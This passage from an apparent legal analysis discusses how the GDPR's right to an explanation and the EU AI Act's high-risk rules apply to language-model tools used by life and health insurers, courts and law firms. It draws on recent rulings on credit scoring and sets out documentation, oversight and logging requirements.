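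A regional court in Bavaria soon applied paragraph 62 in a detailed order (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025). A woman had applied to several banks for loans of about 2,500 to 3,000 euros, and all of them refused. She sued the credit agency that had supplied her scores. For each of 19 enquiries, the court ordered the agency to disclose the score, the data behind it, and the score she would have had without each item of data.

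Such an order would give three figures to the applicant in the invented points table, who has 75 points and is refused because the table rejects anyone with 70 or more. She would have 35 points without smoking, 55 without high blood pressure, and 60 without her parent's heart disease. She would learn that smoking counted most and that removing any one of the three factors would have prevented the refusal.

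The Bayreuth court also required the agency to group similar items that make no difference individually and to state what the score would be without the whole group. This rule would be useful for medical files. If three hospital letters mention the same asthma, deleting one may not change the model's output, because the other two still mention it.

The court considered this kind of disclosure more useful to her than the formula, since it shows people what to avoid, and less useful to competitors trying to copy the scoring system. It therefore rejected the agency's general reference to trade secrets. The court also awarded her 3,000 euros for feeling powerless because she did not know which data counted against her, although it accepted that she might well not have got the loans even if the agency had followed the rules.

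The Datenschutzbehörde's *Datenschutzbeschwerde (Automatisierte Entscheidungen im Einzelfall einschließlich Profiling)* (2025) concerns a poor explanation that many companies might think adequate. A man had applied for electricity and gas through an agent. Within a minute he received a welcome message and then a refusal, based on a score from the credit agency KSV1870. When he asked for the logic behind the score, KSV1870 listed its variables and told him that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The authority found this worthless because no other effect is possible. It was equally critical of the statement that unpaid debts harm a person's creditworthiness and property improves it, because anyone would guess that.

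The authority gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation, with these elements:

- the specific personal data used and the mathematical and statistical principles of the calculation
- the importance of each input and how it influenced the result
- the possible effects of the score on a contract
- wording that an average person can understand

The energy supplier had to meet the same requirements. It had only referred the man to the credit agency's information, and it denied having made an automated decision. The authority accepted that the supplier could lawfully automate its credit checks, because spending even half an hour on each of at least 6,000 applications a month would have taken about 18 full-time employees. But the supplier still had to explain its automated decisions. An insurer that buys a risk assessment should not expect to satisfy Article 15 by sending the applicant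 to the seller. Both companies could appeal against the decision to the Federal Administrative Court.

Regulators also impose fines for inadequate explanations. A financial company in Hamburg had automatically refused credit cards to several customers with good credit and did not adequately answer their requests for reasons. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), from the city's data protection commissioner, reports a fine of 492,000 euros. The company accepted the fine, which the commissioner had reduced considerably because the company cooperated and improved its process. The announcement does not mention Dun & Bradstreet, but the commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, took a similar position. He said that an organisation whose software makes decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons intelligibly, and he expressly included AI.

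Other rulings limit who can use the right. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), held in June 2026 that Article 15(1)(h) requires a specific automated decision that actually affected the person. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. The data protection authority later ordered the credit agency to explain the logic, and a lower court upheld the order without establishing whether any decision had followed. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that it was not enough that the score might have played a part. LG Bayreuth likewise required the woman to show that particular companies had turned her down, but it then presumed that the scores they had paid for had strongly influenced their decisions. The life-insurance applicant has a refusal letter, so her difficulty is more likely to be proving the model's role.

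The Court of Justice has since ruled that a controller may refuse even a first access request if the person made it solely to generate a claim for compensation, according to *A request for access to one's own personal data may be considered* (2026), a notice from the Maltese data protection authority (IDPC). The man in that case had asked for his data thirteen days after subscribing to an optician's newsletter. An applicant who wants to know why an insurer refused her clearly has a reason to ask other than compensation, even if she later claims damages.

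### A five-part test

An insurer can check a draft explanation against the Court's requirements by asking five questions, though the Court did not set those requirements out as a list.

| Part | Question | Paragraphs | A refusal letter that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data used | Can she tell which of her data the system used? | 61 | "We considered your medical information." |
| Procedure and principles | Does it explain how the system got from those data to this result? | 58, 66 | "We use artificial intelligence to assess risk." |
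| Truth | Is that how the system really produced the result? | 58, 65 | It blames asthma, but the model would have recommended refusal without it. |
| Intelligibility | Can an ordinary applicant understand it? | 58–61 | It attaches the model's logs and a technical manual. |
| Usefulness for contesting | Does she know what to correct or dispute? | 55, 56 | "Your overall risk profile did not meet our criteria." |

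On the first part, the English text of paragraph 61 mentions only which data the system used. The summary in the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release also mentions how the system used them. The press release is not binding, but the rest of the judgment supports including this, because a list of data alone would not explain a procedure.

An explanation has to pass all five parts of the test, and different tools tend to fail different parts. A credit agency can print its formula, which is true, but most people cannot use it. A language model can write the applicant a clear and courteous letter that names her data, gives a reason and tells her what to dispute. That letter would seem to pass the other four parts, but a reader cannot tell from the letter alone whether it is true.

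### What "actually applied" means for a language model

A credit agency can state the principles of its score before anyone applies for a loan. The life insurer can state the guidelines and instructions it gave the language model, but these are only the principles it wanted the model to apply. In the asthma example, the stated reasons matched the guidelines, but the recommendation depended on the depressive episode. The rulings from Vienna and Bayreuth concern scores, so they do not settle what the insurer must explain in such a case.

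On a lenient reading, the insurer complies by explaining the procedure as far as anyone can know it. It tells the applicant which documents and guidelines the model was given, what the model recommended and what the insurer did with the recommendation. The judgment offers some support for this reading, since the Court wanted a concise explanation and quoted the Working Party's guidelines, which do not require controllers to disclose the full algorithm. A supporter could add that a language model has no principles in the ordinary sense, and that the GDPR cannot require a company to disclose something that doesn't exist.

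On a strict reading, the insurer must find out what produced this recommendation and tell the applicant. The guidelines and the model's stated reasons count as principles "actually applied" only if the insurer has evidence that the model followed them in her case. Without that evidence, the insurer cannot give the explanation that Article 15 requires.

The strict reading fits the judgment better. The explanation allowed by the lenient reading would be the same for every applicant whose file went through the tool, including those the insurer accepted, so it would not explain why this woman was refused. The Datenschutzbehörde rejected that kind of general description in its circular and later ordered disclosure of the influence of each input. The facts of Dun & Bradstreet also support the strict reading, because the agency had given CK an account that did not match the profile behind the refusal.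 The argument that the model has no principles to disclose is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 61, which makes no exception for systems too complex to explain.

Under the strict reading, the insurer needs the main reasons and needs to know that they are true. It does not have to trace billions of calculations, and a letter that did so would fail under paragraph 59. A counterfactual explanation can supply much of what the insurer needs if the insurer has tested it by running the model on a changed file. If the insurer only asks the model what would have changed its recommendation, the answer is also generated text and needs testing too.

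Even a tested counterfactual may not explain the "principles" applied, because that word suggests something more general than one result. In a points table, smoking counts for 40 points in every application, but a language model may recommend refusal because of a depressive episode in one file and disregard a similar episode in another. The insurer can truthfully tell this applicant that the episode made the difference in her case, but it would have to test many other files before telling her that the model treats such episodes as a serious risk. It is uncertain whether a court would require that, but paragraph 62 suggests that a well-tested explanation of the individual result could be enough for profiling.

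Under Articles 13 and 14, the insurer usually has to inform applicants before the model has read their files. At that stage it can only describe the documents, the guidelines and what its tests have shown about the model's behaviour. The lenient reading is more convincing here, since there is no individual result to explain yet. After a refusal, the applicant can use Article 15 to ask about it. An insurer that cannot find out what produced a refusal should not let the model make such decisions. It can choose a tool whose results it can explain, or have an underwriter actually decide.

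## Deciding whether a tool is high-risk, and what applies if it is not

An insurer can take its refusals outside Article 22 of the GDPR by having an underwriter actually decide each application. Its tool can still be high-risk under the AI Act, because Article 6(2) makes a system high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the uses in Annex III, and an underwriter's review does not change that purpose.

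The fullest guide to classification is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, which publishes compliance advice, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Secure Privacy expects supervisory authorities to start from the Commission's reading anyway, so a company that classifies its tool differently should write down why.

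### Intended purpose and the three relevant entries

A system's intended purpose is the use its provider has in mind, judged by the instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The provider must classify the system before marketing it or putting it into service, even if no one has used it yet. A single purpose from Annex III is enough, even if it is not the system's main purpose.

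The AI Act covers only AI systems, which infer from their input how to produce an output. A language model does this, but a points table written by an insurer's staff probably does not, because people set every rule in it. The Act may therefore not apply to the table, even though it is the easiest tool to explain. The GDPR would still require an explanation of any refusal the table produced automatically.

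Three entries in Annex III matter for law and insurance:

- Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to evaluate people's eligibility for "essential public assistance benefits and services, including healthcare services". It also covers systems for granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming those benefits.
- Point 5(c) covers systems for "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons" in life and health insurance.
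- Point 8(a) covers systems that help a judicial authority with "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and with applying that law to the case before it. The authority may use the system itself or have someone use it on its behalf. The entry extends to similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

### Underwriting is on the list and claims handling is not

The European Commission defines risk assessment as evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to offer, refuse or revoke cover, and on what terms. Pricing means setting the premium. Point 5(c) joins the two with "and", but the Commission treats either as sufficient, since an assessment can lead to a refusal without producing a price.

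The life insurer's tool is clearly high-risk on this reading. The European Commission gives the example of a system that reviews life-insurance applications using the applicant's health, family history and occupation, together with mortality tables. A language model that reads hospital letters still qualifies even if it never uses a mortality table, because the example describes only what is "usually" the case and the model's recommendation still guides whether the insurer accepts the applicant.

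Point 5(c) also covers accident and sickness insurance, private long-term care insurance, personal pensions, and life policies that repay a loan if the borrower dies. It does not cover motor or household insurance, so an insurer could use the same language model to price car insurance without the model being high-risk.

The health insurer's tool falls outside point 5(c) because the European Commission excludes claims management. A claims tool checks whether a claim is valid under the policy or works out how much to pay, and the Commission distinguishes this from assessing risk. The Commission accepts that the result may affect what people get from their insurance.

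The entry's wording supports the Commission's exclusion, because when a patient claims for treatment, the insured event has already happened and the insurer is no longer estimating how likely it is. The drafting history also supports it. A Council compromise text of November 2021 listed claims assessment alongside premium setting and underwriting, but the final Act does not mention it. The exclusion is still open to criticism, because Recital 58 justifies the entry by the harm such systems can do to people's livelihoods and health, and an insurer that refuses to pay for an operation may do more harm than one that turns down an application.

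There is also a practical reason to treat decisions on applications differently from decisions on claims. An insurer is largely free to choose whom it covers, so a refused applicant may have little basis for a challenge until she knows why she was refused. A patient who already has a policy can ask a court whether it covers her treatment, and the court can decide that without knowing how the model reached its recommendation.

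A claims tool can still become high-risk if the insurer also uses it to assess risk or set prices. Suppose it searches the patient's reports for an illness she failed to declare and recommends cancelling her policy. The Commission's definition of risk assessment includes revoking cover and changing its terms, so that use would probably fall under point 5(c). Using her claims to set next year's premium probably would too.

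It also matters who runs the health insurance, because the same software could be high-risk at a statutory sickness fund and not at a private insurer. The European Commission's definition of a public authority includes bodies with special legal powers that perform services of public interest, which could describe a sickness fund. If such a fund used the tool to decide whether a patient was entitled to treatment, the tool could be high-risk under point 5(a). One of the Commission's examples under that point is a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular person's application for care benefits.

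Point 5(c) does not cover tools for designing life-insurance products, as long as they do not assess or price individual cases. A tool that calculates the premium for a risk group is covered, because the members of that group will pay it. Fraud detection is also excluded if it is a separate system, but adding a fraud check to an underwriting tool does not exempt the tool.

During the negotiations, Insurance Europe, the insurers' federation, opposed putting insurance on the high-risk list, arguing that existing law already dealt with the risks. EU insurance law requires sound governance, but it gives a refused applicant no general right to learn how a model affected the decision, so it would not have replaced the protection the AI Act adds for applicants.

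### Judges' tools and lawyers' tools

The European Commission's first example for point 8(a) is a system that analyses the facts and submissions, identifies the applicable law and drafts all or part of a judgment. The court's drafting tool closely matches this example and is high-risk even though the judge edits and signs the text. The Commission also includes tools that draft small claims decisions from templates. It treats research and applying the law as alternatives in point 8(a), so a tool that helps with only one of them is covered.

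Whether a legal research tool is high-risk depends on whether it interprets sources or only finds them. A tool that searches case law by keyword or area of law is a search engine and falls outside point 8(a). If it reads the facts of a case, selects precedents and suggests how they apply, it is high-risk. Many research tools built on language models are designed to do this when a judge uploads a file.

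The Commission places these court tools outside the entry:

- speech-to-text systems that transcribe hearings
- software that anonymises judgments
- programs that assign cases by workload or specialisation
- chatbots that tell the public about deadlines and forms
- systems that search the evidence or arrange documented events in order of date

The last item is difficult to apply to a language model. The European Commission assumes that such a system organises the evidence without evaluating it. If an email puts a meeting on 3 May and a witness puts it on 10 May, a model that enters only one date in the chronology has interpreted the evidence. A court could reduce this problem by requiring the tool to show both dates with their sources. Transcription can raise a similar problem, because the Commission would reconsider its answer if the system also summarised the transcript or selected the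 main arguments.

The law firm's research assistant normally falls outside point 8(a), even when it analyses a client's facts and selects precedents. Lawyers represent parties, and the European Commission does not regard them as acting on behalf of a court. The same goes for experts hired by a party. A court-appointed expert may be covered, because the court instructs the expert and controls the task.

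The same research product can therefore be high-risk when a judge uses it and fall outside point 8(a) when a law firm does. The distinction is defensible, because the opposing lawyer and the judge can both challenge a bad argument, while a litigant can challenge a bad judgment only on appeal. But a firm should check how its provider markets the product. If the provider offers one system to both courts and law firms, that system has a purpose listed in Annex III and, under the reasoning in the guidelines, appears to be high-risk for all its customers. The provider could avoid this by offering a separate version for lawyers only.

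A lawyer who sits as an arbitrator is in a different position from one who represents a client. Recital 61 applies point 8(a) to dispute-resolution bodies whose proceedings have legal effects for the parties, and the European Commission gives arbitration as a clear example. If an arbitral tribunal used the firm's assistant to apply the law to the dispute, this would resemble a judge using it. It is less certain whether a sole arbitrator working outside any institution counts as a "body".

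Mediation usually ends in a voluntary agreement, so tools for mediators are normally not high-risk. A decision that binds only one side is enough to make a tool high-risk. This could affect insurance disputes, because Germany's insurance ombudsman can issue decisions of up to 10,000 euros that bind the insurer but not the customer. For consumer disputes, the 2025 amendments to the EU directive on alternative dispute resolution require that parties be told if the body uses automated means in its decision-making, and allow them to ask a person to review the outcome. These safeguards apply whether or not the software is an AI system.

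### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

A provider can treat a system as not high-risk, despite its purpose, if the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by correcting the style of a judgment.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
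- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing or translating documents.

The European Commission interprets these conditions narrowly because they limit rules that protect fundamental rights. Recommending a result in a particular case does not count as preparatory work, because the recommendation plays a decisive role. A provider also cannot obtain an exception simply by requiring a person to approve the output. The court's drafting tool therefore has no realistic claim to an exception.

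None of the four exceptions applies if the system profiles people in the GDPR's sense. The life insurer therefore cannot use them, because its tool evaluates the applicant's health. The person profiled need not be the applicant. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that checks recruitment decisions for inconsistencies loses its exception because it evaluates the recruiters.

Language-model tools that summarise documents are the hardest to classify. The European Commission says a system that summarises medical reports for a decision on public healthcare benefits can qualify as procedural or preparatory if the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports. An insurer could argue by analogy that a tool qualifies too if it only summarises an applicant's file, without rating or recommending anything.

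The analogy is weaker than it looks because the Commission also holds that a tool does more than a narrow procedural task if it labels documents as "useful" or "less useful", and a model that reduces forty pages to one has to select what to keep. The exception is most convincing if the summary links each statement to the original page and the underwriter reads the important pages. A summary organised around risk factors, or one that describes a condition as serious, comes close to evaluating the applicant's health and so to profiling.

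The provider assesses for itself whether an exception applies. It must document the assessment before marketing the system and register the system in an EU database. The EU shortened the registration form in its July 2026 amendments but kept the duty to register. An insurer can therefore look up a tool before buying it and ask the vendor to explain its assessment. A market surveillance authority can reject the assessment, and penalize the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

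### Combined modules and general-purpose products

Language-model tools often consist of several parts. The life insurer's tool might use one module to convert scans to text, another to retrieve passages from the underwriting manual, a third to summarise the file and a fourth to recommend a result. The first module might qualify for an exception on its own, but the European Commission would assess all four as one system if their combined output materially influences the decision. It applies the same approach to AI agents that coordinate their actions. A provider cannot avoid classification by selling the parts separately if it configures them to work together.

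A part of the tool stays outside the high-risk system only if it is separable and doesn't shape the output that influences the case. The insurer's general translation service, which staff also use for letters and contracts, might qualify. The retrieval module probably would not, because the passages it fetches determine which guidelines the model applies to the applicant.

The documentation for a general-purpose product, such as a chatbot sold to offices of every kind, may never mention insurance or courts. The European Commission proposes to treat such a product as high-risk if its materials present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service would not prevent this if the provider's advertising showed the product assessing insurance applications.

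This is one of the more contestable parts of the draft. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and a company that has never mentioned underwriting can reasonably say it did not specify that use. The Act also treats foreseeable misuse separately, and such misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. But a provider that advertises its product for every kind of office work has arguably chosen a purpose broad enough to include underwriting. Providers will probably respond by writing clearer exclusions, which would shift responsibility to their customers.

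Under Article 25, an insurer that changes a product's intended purpose so that the product becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. For example, an insurer that builds an underwriting tool on a general-purpose chatbot, contrary to the chatbot's terms, would have to meet those obligations itself.

### When the rules apply, and to which systems

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, including all those discussed here, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86, the right to an explanation, is in another chapter and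 has its own application date.

One reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), whose timeline was updated this October. By then the bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

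Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system already in use only if its design changes significantly after a cut-off date. One passage of the European Commission's draft ties the cut-off to the date when the high-risk rules start to apply, which would now be 2 December 2027, but elsewhere the draft gives the original date of 2 August 2026. Recital 39 of the amending regulation supports the later date, since it describes systems on the market "before the relevant provisions" apply. A provider that intends to rely on this exemption should confirm the cut-off in the amended Article 111(2).

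The exemption applies to a type and model of system. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy before the cut-off, it may keep selling copies of the same design afterwards, so an insurer could in principle buy an exempt underwriting tool in 2029.

Language-model tools may not stay exempt for long, because developers retire old models and vendors replace the model inside a product to improve it. It is unclear from the recital whether replacing the model counts as a significant change of design. It probably does when the model produces the recommendations, since a new model can change both the recommendations and the reasons for them.

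Under the original Article 111(2), as the European Commission describes it, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities had to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changed. Such systems would ordinarily include a court's drafting tool. The Commission wrote this before the amendment, so courts should check this date as well. A private life insurer has no such deadline, so an applicant could still face an unchanged, exempt system after 2030.

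### Insurance tools outside the high-risk category

The health insurer's claims tool must comply with the GDPR and insurance law. EIOPA's *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) explains to national supervisors how to apply insurance law to AI systems. It excludes systems that the AI Act prohibits or treats as high-risk, according to GRC Report's *EIOPA Lays Out AI Governance Expectations for Insurance Sector*. It creates no new rules, as DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) points out. The binding duties come from existing laws, chiefly Solvency II, which governs how insurers manage risk, and the Insurance Distribution Directive, which governs how they sell and requires them to treat customers fairly.

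In its announcement, EIOPA (2025) lists explainability among its considerations, along with record-keeping, fairness, data governance, cyber security and human oversight. In the opinion, EIOPA expects insurers to be able to explain their systems' outcomes meaningfully and to adapt each explanation to its recipient. A supervisor or auditor needs to understand how the whole system works, while a customer needs the main reasons in plain language. Because the approach is proportionate to risk, an insurer should expect to do more for a tool that recommends rejecting claims for medical treatment than for one that sorts incoming post.

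However, a patient cannot enforce the opinion herself. If an employee really assessed her claim, she may have no right under the GDPR to learn the logic involved, and Article 86 of the AI Act does not apply if the tool is not high-risk. She can still request her personal data and demand the payment due under her policy.

Actuaries have welcomed the opinion's clarity. In a November 2025 note, the Actuarial Association of Europe argues that actuaries are well placed to help govern AI because they work under professional standards and disciplinary oversight (AAE (2025)). An insurer does benefit from having someone who is personally accountable for a model. But actuaries' traditional expertise is in statistical models with known variables, and that alone does not enable them to find out why a language model recommended rejecting a claim. The association also has an obvious interest in a larger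 role for its members.

EIOPA's opinion does not cover the life insurer's tool because the AI Act will regulate it, but most of the Act's requirements for the tool do not apply until December 2027. Solvency II and the GDPR still apply in the meantime, so supervisors and applicants have some legal means to act.

Some of the AI Act's transparency rules apply to tools in any risk category. Under Article 50, people must be able to tell when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text must also generally mark the text in a machine-readable way, unless the tool only assists with standard editing. Providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 have four more months to add the marking. Through these rules, a patient may learn that software wrote a letter, but the rules don't require an explanation of why her claim failed.

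### Professional rules for lawyers and judges

For the law firm, professional duties matter more than the AI Act. An October 2025 guide from the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe applies lawyers' existing duties, including confidentiality, competence and independence, to generative AI. A lawyer should understand a tool's limits, check its output before relying on it, and keep client information out of services that do not protect it. The guide is not binding, but national bars can discipline lawyers who breach the underlying duties.

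Courts have already dealt with lawyers who did not check their references. In July 2025 the local court in Cologne criticised a lawyer in a family case for a submission with invented references, which the court attributed to AI. It noted that German professional law forbids lawyers from knowingly spreading untruths.

Some countries have gone further. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 allows lawyers and other professionals to use AI only to support work that remains predominantly human, and requires them to tell clients in plain language which systems they use. It also reserves to judges all decisions on interpreting the law and assessing facts and evidence, whether or not the AI Act classifies a court's tools as high-risk. The Council of Europe's guidelines on generative AI in courts also apply regardless of that classification, but they do not bind judges.

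These rules require a lawyer to make sure the model's answer is right, but none of them requires the lawyer to explain how the model arrived at it. A lawyer can check the answer by reading the legislation and judgments. An underwriter has no comparable source for checking whether an applicant should be refused.

The four cases come out as follows under the draft guidelines, assuming that the health insurer is private.

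| Case | Classification | Reason | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life insurer's underwriting tool | High-risk, point 5(c) | It assesses an applicant's risk, and profiling rules out the exceptions | Limiting the tool to neutral summaries or document handling |
| Health insurer's claims tool | Not high-risk | It checks claims against the policy | Use by a public sickness fund (5(a)); use to cancel or reprice policies (5(c)) |
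| Court's drafting tool | High-risk, point 8(a) | It analyses the file and applies the law to the facts | Limiting the tool to transcription, or to correcting the style of the judge's own draft |
| Law firm's research assistant | Not high-risk | Lawyers act for parties, not for the court | A provider that also markets it to courts; use by an arbitral tribunal |

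## Building the records, instructions and oversight that the AI Act requires

The life insurer's underwriting tool and the court's drafting tool are both high-risk. From 2 December 2027, unless the exemption for older systems applies, their providers must document the tools, build in logging, write instructions for users and design the tools so that people can oversee them. An insurer that built its own tool must do all of this itself. The AI Act lets providers of insurance and court systems assess their own conformity, so no outside body checks the work before the tool goes into use. An authority may still ask to see the documentation years later, because Article 18 requires the provider to keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market.

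### Technical documentation

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before marketing the system or putting it into service, and to keep it up to date. The documentation is meant for authorities, so neither the applicant nor the underwriter can expect to see it. The contents listed in Annex IV include the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, signed and dated test reports, and an assessment of the technical measures that deployers need to interpret the output. A provider that built on another company's pre-trained model must also describe how it used or modified that model.

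The provider of the life insurer's tool can describe which software converts the scans, how the tool selects passages from the underwriting manual, which model it uses and what instructions the model receives. The provider cannot describe how the model weighs asthma against depression, because nobody decided that. Test results showing how the tool behaves are the most useful evidence it can record on that point. Under Annex IV, the provider must also describe "the relevance of the different parameters", which a credit agency can do with a list of weights. The provider of a language-model tool has no such list and would do better to describe the choices it controls, such as how many passages the tool retrieves.

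Smaller providers can use a simplified form, which the European Commission must produce. The July 2026 amendments extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to 150 million euros, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Many vendors of insurance software are probably small enough to use the form. It shortens the paperwork, but providers must still cover the elements of Annex IV.

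### An explainable model or an interpretable output

Article 13 comes closest to requiring explainable systems, but its wording is qualified. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, which requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Under Article 13(3)(b)(iv), the instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output".

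The words "where applicable" would be pointless if every high-risk system had to have such capabilities. The drafting history supports this reading. In June 2023 the European Parliament wanted providers to use all available technical means to make the output interpretable, and wanted users to know enough about the system to explain its decisions to the people affected. The final Article 13 contains neither requirement. It also ties the required transparency to the duties in one section of the Act, which include following the instructions and monitoring and overseeing the system. The applicant's right to an explanation is in a different chapter, in Article 86. An underwriting tool could therefore be transparent enough for the underwriter's work but not for the insurer to explain a decision to the applicant.

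"Interpret" in Article 13 has to mean more than "read". A credit score of 412 needs interpreting because a bank employee cannot tell from the number alone whether it is good or bad. Anyone can read a language model's output such as "decline: asthma with a recent hospital admission", but if that were enough, Article 13 would require almost nothing of the systems that are hardest to explain. Recital 72 also refers to enabling deployers to understand how a system works and what its strengths and limitations are. To use the recommendation appropriately, an underwriter needs to know how often such recommendations are wrong, in what kinds of file, and whether the stated reasons are any guide to what produced the recommendation.

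The Act is therefore better read as requiring an interpretable output, not an explainable model. But Article 13(2) requires the instructions to be complete, correct and clear, so a provider that presents the tool's own stated reasons as the explanation for its output needs evidence that those reasons do explain it. A better instruction than "The tool explains each recommendation" might be: "The tool writes reasons for each recommendation. In tests on 400 files, removing the condition it named changed the recommendation in 290." (The figures are invented.) An underwriter who reads this knows to treat the reasons as a starting point for further checks.

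The same instructions should give the error rate for refusals separately, name the types of document the system handles poorly (handwritten letters, for instance), and state how often repeated runs on one file disagree. Where relevant, they must also describe how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. Article 26(1) obliges the deployer to follow the instructions when using the system. If they require underwriters to open the original hospital letters before refusing anyone, an insurer whose staff read only the summary breaches the AI Act and weakens its position under the GDPR.

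### What the model's maker must pass on

The provider of an underwriting tool often knows little about the language model inside it. Article 53 addresses this by placing duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. These duties have applied since August 2025, but makers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

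A maker must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum:

- the tasks the model is meant for, and the kinds of system that can include it
- its acceptable-use policy, licence and release date
- its architecture and number of parameters
- the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
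- the technical means needed to integrate it
- the type and origin of its training data, and how the maker curated them

None of these items would help an underwriter explain a refusal. Annex XII does not mention whether the model's stated reasons are faithful, whether its outputs are repeatable or how long it will remain available. A provider could argue that the general duty covers some of this, since it needs to know the model's limitations to write correct instructions. But the model's maker may not know them either, and the Act does not oblige it to find out how its model behaves on medical files.

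Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. An insurer with a large budget can negotiate such terms. A small software company that accepts a model maker's standard conditions online will find it harder. The AI Office may publish template terms, but their use is voluntary. Makers of free and open-source models need not supply the Annex XII information unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The written agreement is still required for general-purpose models, because Article 25(4) expressly excludes them from its exemption for open-source tools and components. But when an insurer simply downloads such a model, it is hard to see who would sign the agreement.

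An insurer that turns a general chatbot into an underwriting tool becomes the tool's provider, and the chatbot's original provider must then cooperate with the insurer. The July 2026 amendments specify that this includes sufficient technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have this duty if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so an insurer that ignores such a term must meet its new obligations without a right to that help.

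### Oversight as part of the design

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider builds some measures into the software and specifies others for the deployer to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

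In an underwriting tool, "disregard" could be a button that sends the file for ordinary assessment without the recommendation attached. The stop function must halt the system "in a safe state". For underwriting, that would mean that new applications wait for a person and the last batch of refusal letters does not go out.

Reversing an output is harder once the insurer has sent the letter. Suppose the insurer finds that for three weeks the tool retrieved an outdated guideline on asthma. The insurer then has to find every applicant whose file the model processed together with that guideline, reopen those applications and assess them again. It can do so only if the tool recorded which passages it retrieved for each file. It would help if the court's tool marked which sentences of a draft came from the model and kept the marks visible while the judge edits. Only testing can establish whether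 underwriters and judges actually use such functions.

### What to record

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. In insurance and courts, the log must record events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after it goes on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, including the people who verified each result.

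Article 12(2) of the AI Act asks for traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", and the purpose of this tool is to assess individual applicants. A provider might argue that a log of errors, response times and software updates is enough, because the Article does not expressly mention reconstructing one applicant's refusal. But if nobody can reconstruct a single assessment from the log, it hardly meets the standard. The insurer also needs a fuller log because the GDPR makes it responsible for showing how it reached its decisions.

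For a tool built on a language model, such a log would contain at least the following.

| Record | What to store | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release, not a name such as "latest" that the vendor can point at a new model | Two applicants' files may have gone to different models without anyone noticing |
| Instructions | The full text sent to the model, with the edition of the guidelines | A reworded instruction can look like a difference between applicants |
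| Input | The original documents and the text that the software extracted from them | If the scan lost the "no" in "no history of asthma", the original will look fine |
| Retrieved documents | The search query and the passages, in order, with their dates | Nobody can tell whether the model received the current guideline |
| Settings | Temperature, random seed, length limit, amount of working allowed | A later rerun tests a different configuration |
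| Output | The complete text before any shortening or reformatting, with whatever working the vendor returns | The underwriter's screen may have shown less than the model wrote |
| Tool calls | Each request the model made to other software, and the answer it received | A drug database may give another answer next year |
| Discarded runs | Outputs that a user or the software rejected, and why | An underwriter could rerun the tool until it agreed with them, and only the last run would survive |
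| Review | Who reviewed the case, which documents they opened, what they changed, their decision, and the times | The insurer cannot show that a person made the decision |

The insurer should also hold these records itself. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers respectively to keep logs, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the only full record of the model's input is on the servers of the model's developer, and that developer is neither provider nor deployer of the underwriting tool, neither article requires anyone to keep that record. The tool should therefore write to its own log before it sends anything to the model and again when the answer comes back.

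Many legal systems also protect the secrecy of judges' deliberations, and a record of every change a judge made to a model's draft would show how the judge's view developed. The court still needs some record to show that the judge did more than sign the draft. It could keep the model's draft and the final judgment under its own control, but not the intermediate versions. Article 74(8) of the Act provides that market surveillance must not affect the independence of the courts.

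### Why the same file can give different outputs
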